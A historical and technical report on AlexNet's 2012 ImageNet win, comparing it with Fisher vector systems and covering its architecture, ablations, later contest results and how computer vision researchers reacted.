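# The 2012 ImageNet result and how convolutional networks became the focus of interpretability research

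## Image recognition before 2012 and the network that entered the contest

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. In October 2012, under the team name SuperVision, they won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, layer after layer, and learns those filters from labelled examples. The rival systems relied on hand-designed features, which are image measurements that researchers specify in advance. Computer vision soon switched to learned features, and researchers began to investigate what convolutional networks had learned. This work is part of interpretability, which tries to explain what trained models have learned and how they reach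 their outputs.

### ImageNet and its contest

The contest took its pictures from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006. Li wanted images for every noun in English, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). The categories came from WordNet, a database of words and the relations between them. Li's group searched for each category's names on image search engines, in several languages, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to check the results. Several workers voted on each picture, with more workers for a hard category such as Burmese cat than for an easier one such as cat. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the contest's organisers (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers rechecked 1,500 of the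 contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, or ILSVRC, began in 2010 and used 1,000 of these categories. It was modelled on PASCAL VOC, an older yearly contest that had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. The 2012 ILSVRC supplied 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a system while its makers adjust it) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers withheld the test labels, so teams submitted their predictions to a server for scoring. No category contained another, but some were very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

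Each image had a single label, though photographs often show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in such a picture shows which fruit the label names, so the rules allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the five guesses. Random guessing would give 99.5%. The organisers had also tried counting only the first guess, and weighting mistakes by how far apart the guessed and correct categories are in WordNet. All three measures ranked the systems in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

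### SIFT, Fisher vectors and a linear classifier

The best entries of 2010 and 2011 were variations on one design. A program measured thousands of small patches of an image, pooled the measurements into one long list of numbers, and passed the list to a simple classifier. Most programs measured the patches with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). A team from Xerox pooled the measurements with Fisher vectors and came second in 2010 and first in 2011.

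SIFT describes a patch by the directions in which its brightness changes. At each of 16 × 16 sample points, it computes the gradient, which is how steeply brightness changes and in which direction. It then divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells. Within each cell, it adds up the gradient strengths in each of eight directions, giving more weight to points near the centre of the patch. The resulting 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers form the descriptor. A uniform change of brightness does not change the descriptor, because gradients are differences between pixels. Scaling the 128 numbers to a fixed length also cancels changes of contrast. Finally, SIFT caps every entry at 0.2 and rescales, so that a few very strong gradients cannot dominate.

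One image yields something like 10,000 descriptors, and the classifier needs a list of fixed length. The older solution was the bag of visual words. Researchers sorted descriptors from many images into clusters, called each cluster a visual word, and described a new image by how many of its patches fell into each. The Fisher vector keeps more. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, model the descriptors as a mixture of Gaussians, that is, of bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre and a spread. For every cluster the vector records how the descriptors of this particular image deviate from the model. Verbeek (2013), in *Fisher Vector image representation*, puts the contents in plain terms: whether more or fewer patches than usual belong to the cluster, where their average lies relative to its centre, and how widely they scatter. The entries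 for the average are

(1 / (T√w_k)) × Σ_t γ_t(k) (x_t − μ_k) / σ_k

where x_t is one of the image's T descriptors, γ_t(k) is the degree to which it belongs to cluster k, and μ_k, σ_k and w_k are that cluster's centre, spread and usual share of descriptors.

A Fisher vector keeps more information than a bag of visual words. Suppose each descriptor is one number instead of 128, and three patches with values 11, 12 and 13 fall into a cluster with centre 10 and spread 2. A bag of visual words stores only the count, 3. A Fisher vector also stores, apart from scaling factors, that the patches' average value, 12, is one spread above the centre.

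The vectors were long. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that takes a descriptor every three pixels at seven scales, compresses each from 128 numbers to 80, and uses 256 clusters. Each cluster has an average and a variance for each of the 80 numbers, which gives 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers. The program computes the vector separately for eight regions of the image to keep a rough record of where things are, which raises the total to 327,680.

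A linear classifier then scores each category by multiplying every entry of the vector by a weight for that category and adding up the products. The categories with the highest scores become the guesses. Researchers usually fitted the weights with a support vector machine, which looks for weights that separate one category's training images from all the others by a clear margin.

People designed nearly all of this pipeline, including the Fisher vector formula and what SIFT measures, down to its eight directions and cap of 0.2. The clusters and the compression were learned from unlabelled descriptors. Labels were used only in the last step, to train the classifier's weights. If SIFT discarded a detail that distinguished two breeds of dog, the classifier could not recover it, however much labelled data it was trained on.

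### How a convolutional network works

A convolutional network replaces the fixed measurement with filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The program lays each filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds up the products, and moves on to the next spot. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) stress that each output depends on only a few inputs and that the same weights are used at every location.

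Here is a tiny greyscale image, with a bright band on a dark ground, and a 2 × 2 filter:

```
image         filter     feature map     after ReLU

0 9 9 0       -1 1       18  0 -18       18  0  0
0 9 9 0       -1 1       18  0 -18       18  0  0
0 9 9 0                  18  0 -18       18  0  0
0 9 9 0
```

At the top left, the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 18. One step to the right, all four pixels are 9, so the sum is 0. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. This filter gives a large positive activation where dark turns to bright from left to right, and a negative one where bright turns to dark. A colour image has three channels, so a filter for it has three sets of weights. A filter in a later layer has one set of weights for each feature map it takes as input.

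Dumoulin and Visin's guide gives a formula for the size of a feature map. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, a stride (step length) of s and a border of p zeros, the output width is (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the division rounded down. In the example, the output width is (4 − 2)/1 + 1 = 3.

The next step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and depth would add nothing. Older networks used smooth curves that flatten out at both ends, where training becomes slow. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) found that a small four-layer network reached the same training error six times faster with ReLU than with one of those curves.

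Max pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest number in each window. AlexNet uses 3 × 3 windows, and one covers the whole map above and outputs 18. This output shows that the edge is somewhere in the window but not exactly where, so a small shift of the object makes little difference to the output.

After several rounds of this, the network puts the numbers from all its feature maps into one list and passes it to fully connected layers, where every neuron has its own weight for every number it receives. The last layer produces one score per category. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

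Training starts from random weights and uses the labels to correct them. Suppose the correct category in that example is the one with probability 0.24. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.41. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is that category's probability, minus 1 for the correct category: 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A weight that multiplies an activation of 2 in the correct category's score then has a slope of 2 × −0.76, or about −1.5. With a step size of 0.01, the update raises that weight by 0.015. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to extend the calculation through the earlier layers, until every weight in every filter has a slope. The program then changes all the weights slightly and repeats the process with the next images.

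### AlexNet's eight layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Max pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5, and ReLU follows every layer but the last. Layers 1 and 2 also have a normalisation step, which damps an activation when neighbouring feature maps are strongly active at the same position. The weight counts below come from multiplying out the filter sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues give.

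| Layer | Filters or neurons | Output before pooling | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3, stride 4 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
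| 6, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

The filters in layer 2 are only 48 deep, although layer 1 produces 96 feature maps, because the network was too big for one graphics card. Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the filters on each of two cards, and in layers 2, 4 and 5 a filter takes input only from the maps on its own card. The 2012 paper gives the image size as 224 × 224 pixels. With that size, the formula produces a first feature map 54 wide, but the paper's count of neurons implies 55. Some later descriptions, such as *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), list the input as 227 × 227, which gives 55.

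The weights add up to 60,954,656, and another 10,568 constants (one per filter or neuron) bring the total to the 60 million parameters of the usual description. They are very unevenly spread. Pooling after layer 5 leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers, and connecting each of those to 4,096 neurons takes about 37.7 million weights. That one layer holds 62% of the network. All five convolutional layers together hold under 4%. (Krizhevsky and colleagues put each of them at no more than 1%, which is slightly off: the third comes to about 1.5%.)

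The convolutional layers have far fewer weights than the fully connected layers because they reuse each weight across the image. Layer 1 applies its 34,848 weights at 3,025 positions, whereas a fully connected layer uses each weight once per image. The convolutional layers therefore perform about nine-tenths of the multiplications, so a parameter count is a poor guide to where in AlexNet image analysis takes place.

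In this report, a unit is either one output channel of a convolutional layer (a single filter and the feature map it produces) or one neuron in a fully connected layer. Layer 5 has 256 units and layer 6 has 4,096.

### Training

Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu. The machine had two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. A training run took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, in batches of 128. That amounts to between 800,000 and 900,000 weight updates. The step size began at 0.01, and Krizhevsky cut it by a factor of ten whenever the error on the validation images stopped falling.

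With 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million training images, the network was at risk of overfitting, which means fitting the training images closely but doing badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues took two main precautions. They enlarged the training set artificially by cutting random 224 × 224 pieces out of 256 × 256 images, mirroring them and shifting their colours. They also used dropout in the first two fully connected layers, which sets each neuron's output to zero with probability one half at every training step so that no neuron can depend on particular others. Apart from these changes, they only resized and cropped the images and subtracted the average training image, so the network worked from raw colour values.

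### Designed and learned measurements

AlexNet's designers still chose the number of layers, the filter sizes, the pooling windows and the dropout rate. Chatfield and colleagues call the older systems "largely handcrafted" and say the same of the structure of convolutional networks, but they note that these networks differ in having a very large number of parameters learned from data. The structure determines how many filters there are and how large an area each one covers, but not what each filter responds to.

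Anyone who knows the SIFT procedure can work out what the 37th number in a descriptor measures without running the procedure. With the cells listed in order, it is the strength of brightness change in the fifth direction within the fifth cell. The 37th unit in AlexNet's fourth layer has 1,728 weights, and all of them are saved, but reading them does not reveal what in a photograph makes the unit respond, because each weight multiplies an activation from layer 3, which in turn depends on layers 2 and 1. Only layer 1 is easy to inspect. Its filters have three colour channels, so Krizhevsky and colleagues could print them as small pictures, which showed stripes at various angles and blobs of colour.

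The older systems were also partly opaque. A decision based on a Fisher vector adds up tens of thousands of weighted entries, and *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used the same method to explain individual decisions by Fisher vector systems and deep networks. But the measurements underlying the older systems' decisions, such as SIFT descriptors, had a known meaning. Nobody had specified what AlexNet's inner layers should measure, so the only way to find out was to study the network after training.

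## What the 2012 contest scores show

### The official results

Six teams entered the classification task in 2012. SuperVision came first by about ten percentage points in the official results (ImageNet, 2012), which include a short description of every entry. The table lists both of SuperVision's scores and the best score from each of the other teams.

| Team | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
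| SuperVision, with extra training data | convolutional networks | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, supplied data only | convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Fisher vectors | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Fisher vectors | 29.6% |
| INRIA and Xerox, second team | Fisher vectors | 34.5% |

The best three of the five rival teams finished within a percentage point of each other. The winning error had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the best hand-designed entry of 2012 did no better than the previous year's winner. (The organisers had changed some of the categories in between, so the comparison is a loose one.)

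Luck in the choice of test images cannot explain SuperVision's lead. Russakovsky and colleagues rescored the entries on at least 20,000 random samples drawn with replacement from the test set. In 99.9% of the samples, SuperVision's error without extra training data was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and ISI's was between 25.7% and 26.7%. These intervals do not include variation from training, as a network trained again from different random weights would score slightly differently.

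The second task, localisation, required a box around the object as well as a label. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. SuperVision's error was 33.5% with extra data and 34.2% without, against 50.0% for Oxford and 53.6% for ISI. A wrong label counted as an error in both tasks, so SuperVision's lead in classification explains part of this gap, but not all of it. If each team used the same labels in both tasks, SuperVision drew an acceptable box for about 78% of the images it had labelled correctly, and Oxford for about 68%.

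In a third task, fine-grained classification, systems had to tell apart 120 breeds of dog, given a box around the dog. ISI won it with Fisher vectors. SuperVision has no entry in the results for this task, so they can't be used to compare the two approaches. The 120 breeds were also among the 1,000 categories of the main task, where SuperVision did well on dogs.

### How much of the lead came from a single network

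The team got AlexNet's usually quoted error of 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks. The single network described in the previous section scored 18.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the errors for each stage, and the last column of the table below compares them with ISI's 26.2%.

| System | Top-5 error | Reduction relative to ISI |
|---|---|---|
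| One network | 18.2% | 31% |
| One network, pre-trained on a larger data set | 16.6% | 37% |
| Five networks averaged | 16.4% | 37% |
| Those five plus two pre-trained networks | 15.3% | 42% |

Averaging helps when networks make different mistakes. If one network gives a high probability to a wrong category and the others do not, averaging lowers that probability. The pre-trained networks had learned to classify the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories, before further training on the contest's own images. The one that scored 16.6% also had a sixth convolutional layer, so its improvement over 18.2% is not due only to more data.

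Of the 10.9 points between ISI and SuperVision's best entry, a single network accounts for 8.0. Averaging five networks adds 1.8, and the two pre-trained networks add the remaining 1.1. The five-network average's error rate of 16.4% is the fairest figure for comparing the teams, because SuperVision used only the supplied data for it and ISI also combined several classifiers, one for each of four kinds of image measurement. Comparing a single AlexNet with ISI's combination is a harder test for AlexNet, but it still makes nearly a third fewer errors.

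Even with a single network, the program averaged ten predictions for each test image. It ran the network on five overlapping pieces of the image (the four corners and the centre) and on their mirror images. On the 2010 contest data, this averaging lowered the error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues found similar margins on other data. On the 2010 test images, their network had an error of 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best published Fisher vector system, a reduction of 34%. On an older ImageNet release with 10,184 categories, a version with one more convolutional layer had an error of 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published result, a reduction of 33%. Neither test was blind, because the researchers had access to the labels, but the results make it unlikely that the 2012 lead depended on a lucky choice of 1,000 categories.

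### Which categories improved

In ImageNet's category-by-category analysis of the 2012 classification results, SuperVision was more accurate than ISI in nearly all of the 1,000 categories. SuperVision's largest leads were 52 percentage points for weasels and 39 for Great Danes. ISI's largest leads were 6 points, for fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences, so SuperVision's higher average did not hide large losses in some categories. With 100 test images per category, a 6-point lead is a difference of six images, and a few gaps of that size would appear by chance among 1,000 categories.

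The two systems did poorly on some of the same objects. SuperVision's worst category was the ladle, at 31% accuracy, and ISI scored 11% on it. Hatchets were near the bottom for both, at 36% and 13%. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the contest workshop slides by Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), lists ladles, hatchets and spatulas as the three hardest categories across all entries, and geysers as the easiest.

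The localisation results were more mixed. SuperVision beat Oxford in 825 of the 1,000 categories, but Oxford tended to win where the object was hard to find. The organisers measured this difficulty by laying the box from one image over the other images in the same category. A category's chance performance is how often that box is good enough. It averages 20.8% over the 1,000 categories, because many photographs show one large object near the middle. For basketballs, which fill about 2% of the picture, it is under 0.1%.

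Oxford localised objects more accurately than SuperVision on average across the 239 categories that were hardest by this measure. It cannot have led in all 239, since it led in at most 175 categories overall. Some of its leads were large. For example, SuperVision correctly labelled and boxed 1% of the volleyballs, and Oxford scored 65 percentage points higher. SuperVision led by about as much on Irish terriers.

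A likely reason is how each team produced its boxes. Oxford ran a separate detector for each category to search the image for regions that resemble the object. SuperVision trained a regression model to predict the coordinates of the box, which Russakovsky and colleagues call the weaker detection method. So although the network was good at naming objects, it was not as good at finding small ones. This weakness hardly affects the overall score because small objects are a minority in the contest, where the average object fills 36% of its image, compared with 24% in PASCAL VOC.

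### What the score depended on

AlexNet differed from the Fisher vector systems in many ways, and a contest score doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Ablations can help, because researchers remove or change one part of a system and measure how the score changes. Krizhevsky and colleagues report several ablations, most of them on the 2010 data.

The normalisation step after the first two layers lowered top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Overlapping pooling windows (3 × 3 windows that move two positions at a time, instead of 2 × 2 windows side by side) lowered it by 0.3. Using two graphics cards lowered it by 1.2, compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in its first four convolutional layers. This last comparison tests the effect of network size, but understates it because the one-card network was more than half as big. According to a footnote in the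 paper, that network kept the full number of filters in layer 5 and full-sized fully connected layers.

The three effects sum to 2.7 points, about a third of the single network's lead over ISI. Ablation effects are not strictly additive, but most of the lead probably came from something else. Random cropping and dropout may have mattered more. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw substantial overfitting when they left out either one, though they give no scores for those runs. They also found that removing any one of the middle layers raised the first-guess error by about 2 points.

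Zeiler and Fergus extended the experiments on removing layers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They first rebuilt AlexNet at New York University, using a program based on the Toronto group's, and got 18.1% on the validation images, compared with the original 18.2%. This reproduced the score, though not with independently written software. They then changed the design and trained each version from scratch.

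| Version of AlexNet | First-guess error on training images | Top-5 error on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.1% | 18.1% |
| Without layer 7 | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8% | 22.1% |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,048 neurons in layers 6 and 7 | 40.3% | 18.8% |
| 8,192 neurons in layers 6 and 7 | 26.8% | 18.1% |

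Removing layers 6 and 7 raises the error by 4.3 points, or nearly a quarter, which is more than the 4.0-point increase from removing layers 3 and 4. Zeiler and Fergus call the increase from removing layers 6 and 7 "slight", but their numbers do not support that description. It would fit the removal of layer 7 alone, which raises the error by 0.3 points.

Still, removing layers 6 and 7 does little damage given that they hold 89% of AlexNet's weights. Without them, the last layer connects directly to the output of layer 5, and the network has about 11.5 million weights instead of 61 million. Layers 3 and 4 hold only 2.5% of the weights, and removing them does almost as much damage. The rows with narrower and wider layers also show that the number of weights matters little. Halving the number of neurons in layers 6 and 7 removes more than half of all the weights but raises the error by only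 0.7 points, and doubling the number does not improve accuracy on new images. The network without layers 3 and 4, or without layers 6 and 7, would still have beaten every Fisher vector entry of 2012.

Removing all four layers raises the error to 50.1%, compared with about 26% if the increases from removing each pair separately simply added up. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network needs a minimum depth, and that no individual section is vital. The four-layer version gets 71.1% of its first guesses wrong on the images it trained on, so it is failing to fit the training images rather than overfitting them.

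Depth is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it, because removing convolutional layers also removes filters and shrinks the area of the image that can affect a unit in the last convolutional layer. The table has one figure for each design, with no repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Zeiler and Fergus also retrained the network after removing layers, so the remaining layers could learn to do some of the missing work. The scores therefore measure how well a network performs when trained without those layers, not what the layers do in the finished AlexNet.

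Neither set of ablations tests the difference between learned and hand-designed features, which later accounts stress most. Testing this would require swapping only the features and keeping the rest of the system fixed.

### The contests from 2013 to 2017

Later contests are a different kind of test, because many other teams adopted the approach. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers' closing slides (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), gives the winning errors and the number of entries for each year. The table combines these figures with the yearly results, for entries that used only the supplied data.

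| Year | Lowest classification error | Lowest localisation error | Entries in all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | 34.2% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29.9% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 25.3% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 9.0% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 6.2% | 115 |

One of the six classification teams used convolutional networks in 2012. In 2013, 16 of 18 did, according to the teams' own descriptions in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013). The exceptions were a University of Tokyo team that continued to use Fisher vectors and a two-person team whose error was 82%. Russakovsky and colleagues report that almost all teams used convolutional networks in 2014. The exact share in later years is hard to determine because some teams disclosed little. For example, ImageNet's 2015 results include no description of an entry that came within 0.02 points of the winning error.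 In ImageNet's results for the final contest, in 2017, the leading teams that described their methods used convolutional networks.

The organisers kept the same classification data from 2012 to 2014, so the fall in error from 16.4% to 6.7% reflects better systems, not easier images. The networks also became deeper. In *Deep Residual Learning*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) count eight layers in the winning networks of 2012 and 2013, 19 and 22 in the two best of 2014, and 152 in their own winning network of 2015. This agrees with the ablations, although the later networks differed from AlexNet in many ways besides depth.

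Hand-designed systems improved too. In 2013, a team from the National University of Singapore entered one with 22.4% error, almost four points better than ISI the year before but still worse than a single AlexNet. Some teams combined the two approaches, but hand-designed features improved the results less and less. In ImageNet's 2014 results, another Singapore entry had 10.3% error with three convolutional networks and 9.8% after the team added traditional features and a new way of merging the predictions.

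Clarifai, Matthew Zeiler's company, won the 2013 contest. It scored 11.7% by averaging several networks, and 11.2% with extra training data. Accounts of the contest often wrongly credit the network in Zeiler and Fergus's paper, usually called ZFNet. The best result in that paper, from averaging six networks, is 14.8%, which Zeiler and Fergus call "some way short" of the winner. They also entered the contest as a separate team, called ZF, and scored 13.5%, behind Clarifai and the Singapore team. The three efforts are easy to confuse because Zeiler took part in all of them, and because Clarifai chose its design with the help of a visualisation method like the one in the paper.

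### A blind test and the features behind the score

The contest gave every team the same training images and hid the test labels, so no team could tune its system to the answers or pick a data set that suited it. The scores therefore establish that SuperVision's networks labelled new photographs more accurately than the best Fisher vector systems of the time. The new photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, like the training photographs, and showed the same 1,000 categories, so a system could do well on them and badly on pictures from another source.

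Top-5 error depends only on the labels a team submits, not on how its network produced them. If nearly every photograph of a gondola showed a canal in Venice, a network could do well on that category by responding either to the shape of the boat or to green water and old façades. Keeping the test labels hidden would not prevent this, because the test photographs would show the same kind of scene.

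The organisers had this problem in mind when they introduced the localisation task in 2011. Russakovsky and colleagues say it was meant to test whether a system had learned the appearance of the object and not its surroundings. SuperVision's win in this task is some evidence that its networks could pick out objects. But the team trained a regression model specifically to predict boxes, using images in which people had already marked the object. Good boxes show that such a model can learn where the gondola is, but the network may still have relied on the water to label the image "gondola".

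Systems can also reach their scores in different ways. In 2013 the Oxford team entered a multi-layer version of the Fisher vector system, with an error of 23.1%, and a convolutional network similar to AlexNet, with 17.7%. Multiplying the two systems' probabilities reduced the error to 15.2%. The Fisher vector system could only help if it ranked the correct category higher on some images that the network got wrong. The two must therefore have relied on partly different properties of the photographs, but the error rates do not show which properties.

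## How computer vision changed after the result

In the 2013 contest, 16 of the 18 classification teams used convolutional networks. Most computer vision researchers never entered the contest, so evidence about the wider field has to come from recollections and publication records. Researchers' recollections can explain what they believed and why they changed their minds, but most date from years later, after the outcome was known. Publication records cover thousands of researchers and don't depend on memory, but they show only what people wrote about and how often others cited it.

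### Neural networks before the contest

In 2017 the magazine *Communications of the ACM* reprinted *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added a prologue. It opens with a paper that Yann LeCun and several colleagues submitted to the leading computer vision conference around the time of the contest. LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwriting since the 1980s. According to the prologue, the conference rejected the paper because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design such a system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task.

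The objection makes sense if a vision paper should teach readers about vision. A paper on SIFT explains what to measure in an image and why, while a paper on a trained network gives a training procedure and a score. But the prologue gives the winners' version of their opponents' reasoning and does not quote the reviews.

In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) found some support for it. They interviewed three anonymous French computer scientists who took part in the revival of neural networks. One, a computer vision researcher, recalled that CVPR, the field's main conference, rejected LeCun's papers, and that nobody wanted to eat with LeCun when he came to the researcher's laboratory as a guest professor. The researcher also said that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train such networks.

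Neural networks were unpopular at CVPR, but the conference did not reject every paper on them. In July 2012 it included one on DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, according to Schmidhuber's article in KDnuggets' *2011* (2021).

Machine learning researchers had a more technical objection. Many of them preferred support vector machines, whose loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so any path that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex. For example, a network with only two weights, u and v, might multiply its input by u and then by v. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the squared error is (uv − 1)². This error is 0 when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it rises to 1 halfway between, where both are 0. Which low point training reaches therefore depends on where it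 starts. In a large network, some low points might be much worse than others, and no theorem guaranteed that training would avoid them.

According to Cardon and colleagues, the machine learning conference NeurIPS (then called NIPS) refused papers by supporters of neural networks in 2007, so they organised their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where they answered this objection. In a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines. He argued that if a method works and theory cannot explain why, the theory is unsuitable. The two low points in the example above are equally good. The supporters believed that large networks have similar symmetries and that, with enough data, it therefore matters little which low point training finds.

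### The workshop in Florence

Krizhevsky presented the contest result in October 2012 at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history that draws on Fei-Fei Li's memoir, describes people standing in the room. Li, who had a baby at home in California, had planned to skip the event but made the twenty-hour trip after seeing the scores. Until then, Li writes, most researchers had seen the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". According to the journalist Cade Metz, LeCun responded to the talk by calling the result "an unequivocal turning point" for the field. LeCun had promoted such networks for over twenty years, so his reaction is weak evidence of what the sceptics thought. Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers were not convinced.

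The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed in March 2018 gave the most vivid account. In it, the field's leading figures raised one objection after another. Someone asked whether the network would still work if the image moved. Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it. Li then asked LeCun whether these networks were really so different from those of the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same.

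The researcher misremembered some details in this account. He or she recalled error rates of 17% for the winner and 27.03% for the best rival, but the official figures are 15.3% and 26.2%, so the size of the lead is about right. The network had 60 million parameters instead of the 100 million recalled. The dialogue, recalled after more than five years, is probably less reliable than the numbers, so the account is better evidence of the mood in the room than of what anyone said.

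Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had been sceptical of neural networks. Before the contest, he told Hinton that they would have to succeed on the real-world data sets that vision researchers used. Malik was in the room in Florence, and recalled in 2017 that the results impressed everyone but that people argued about how general they were. They asked whether the network would help with other tasks, such as finding objects in a picture, and whether other groups could reproduce the result. They also asked what guaranteed that the weights would be any good, since training could stop at a point where the error was low but not the lowest possible.

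According to Malik, sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to test the approach, and the evidence was clear within a year or two. As evidence that it worked on other tasks, he cites R-CNN, a system by Ross Girshick, Malik and colleagues that adapted AlexNet to detect objects. Students and company engineers also learned to train these networks and got consistent results in many settings. For example, the rebuilt AlexNet in New York came within 0.1 points of the original's error. The question about guarantees still had no theoretical answer in 2017, but Malik was content to leave it to the theoreticians because training kept working in practice.

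Malik's account suggests that the contest result made researchers take neural networks seriously enough to test them, and that their own experiments then persuaded them. Malik had a stake in this story as a co-author of R-CNN, but he also admits to having been wrong, which people seldom invent.

In slides for CVPR in June 2013, eight months after Florence, LeCun (2013) wrote that learned features had "caused revolutions" in several fields. For object recognition, the slides list SIFT and similar features in 2005 and 2006, and convolutional networks trained purely on labelled images in 2012. They date deep networks in speech recognition from 2010 and convolutional networks in scene labelling from 2008. So even LeCun, who had called AlexNet a turning point, placed it within a longer series of changes.

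Companies reacted quickly too. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, and Google bought it within months for $44 million, according to Understanding AI.

### DanNet and the dispute over credit

Schmidhuber objects to histories that begin in 2012. DanNet, a convolutional network named after its main developer, Dan Cireşan, ran on graphics cards, as AlexNet did, and won four image contests before AlexNet won any. *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* lists them: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in March 2012, and object detection in large images in September 2012, where the task was to find dividing cells in breast tissue. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber counts eight contest wins for his laboratory's deep networks between 2009 and 2012.

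Schmidhuber criticized, among other work, a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another long-standing supporter of neural networks. They wrote that convolutional networks had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer-vision and machine-learning communities" until the 2012 ImageNet contest. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes this and argues that the review leaves out the people who first ran neural networks on graphics cards and those who first used max pooling.

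Much of DanNet's priority is undisputed. Krizhevsky and colleagues cited Cireşan's work in their 2012 paper and called their own design "somewhat similar" to it. Cireşan's group trained several separate networks, called columns, and averaged their outputs, whereas the two halves of AlexNet exchange information in some layers. Both designs descend from LeCun's. Understanding AI compares AlexNet with a network LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had one more layer but a thousand times as many parameters.

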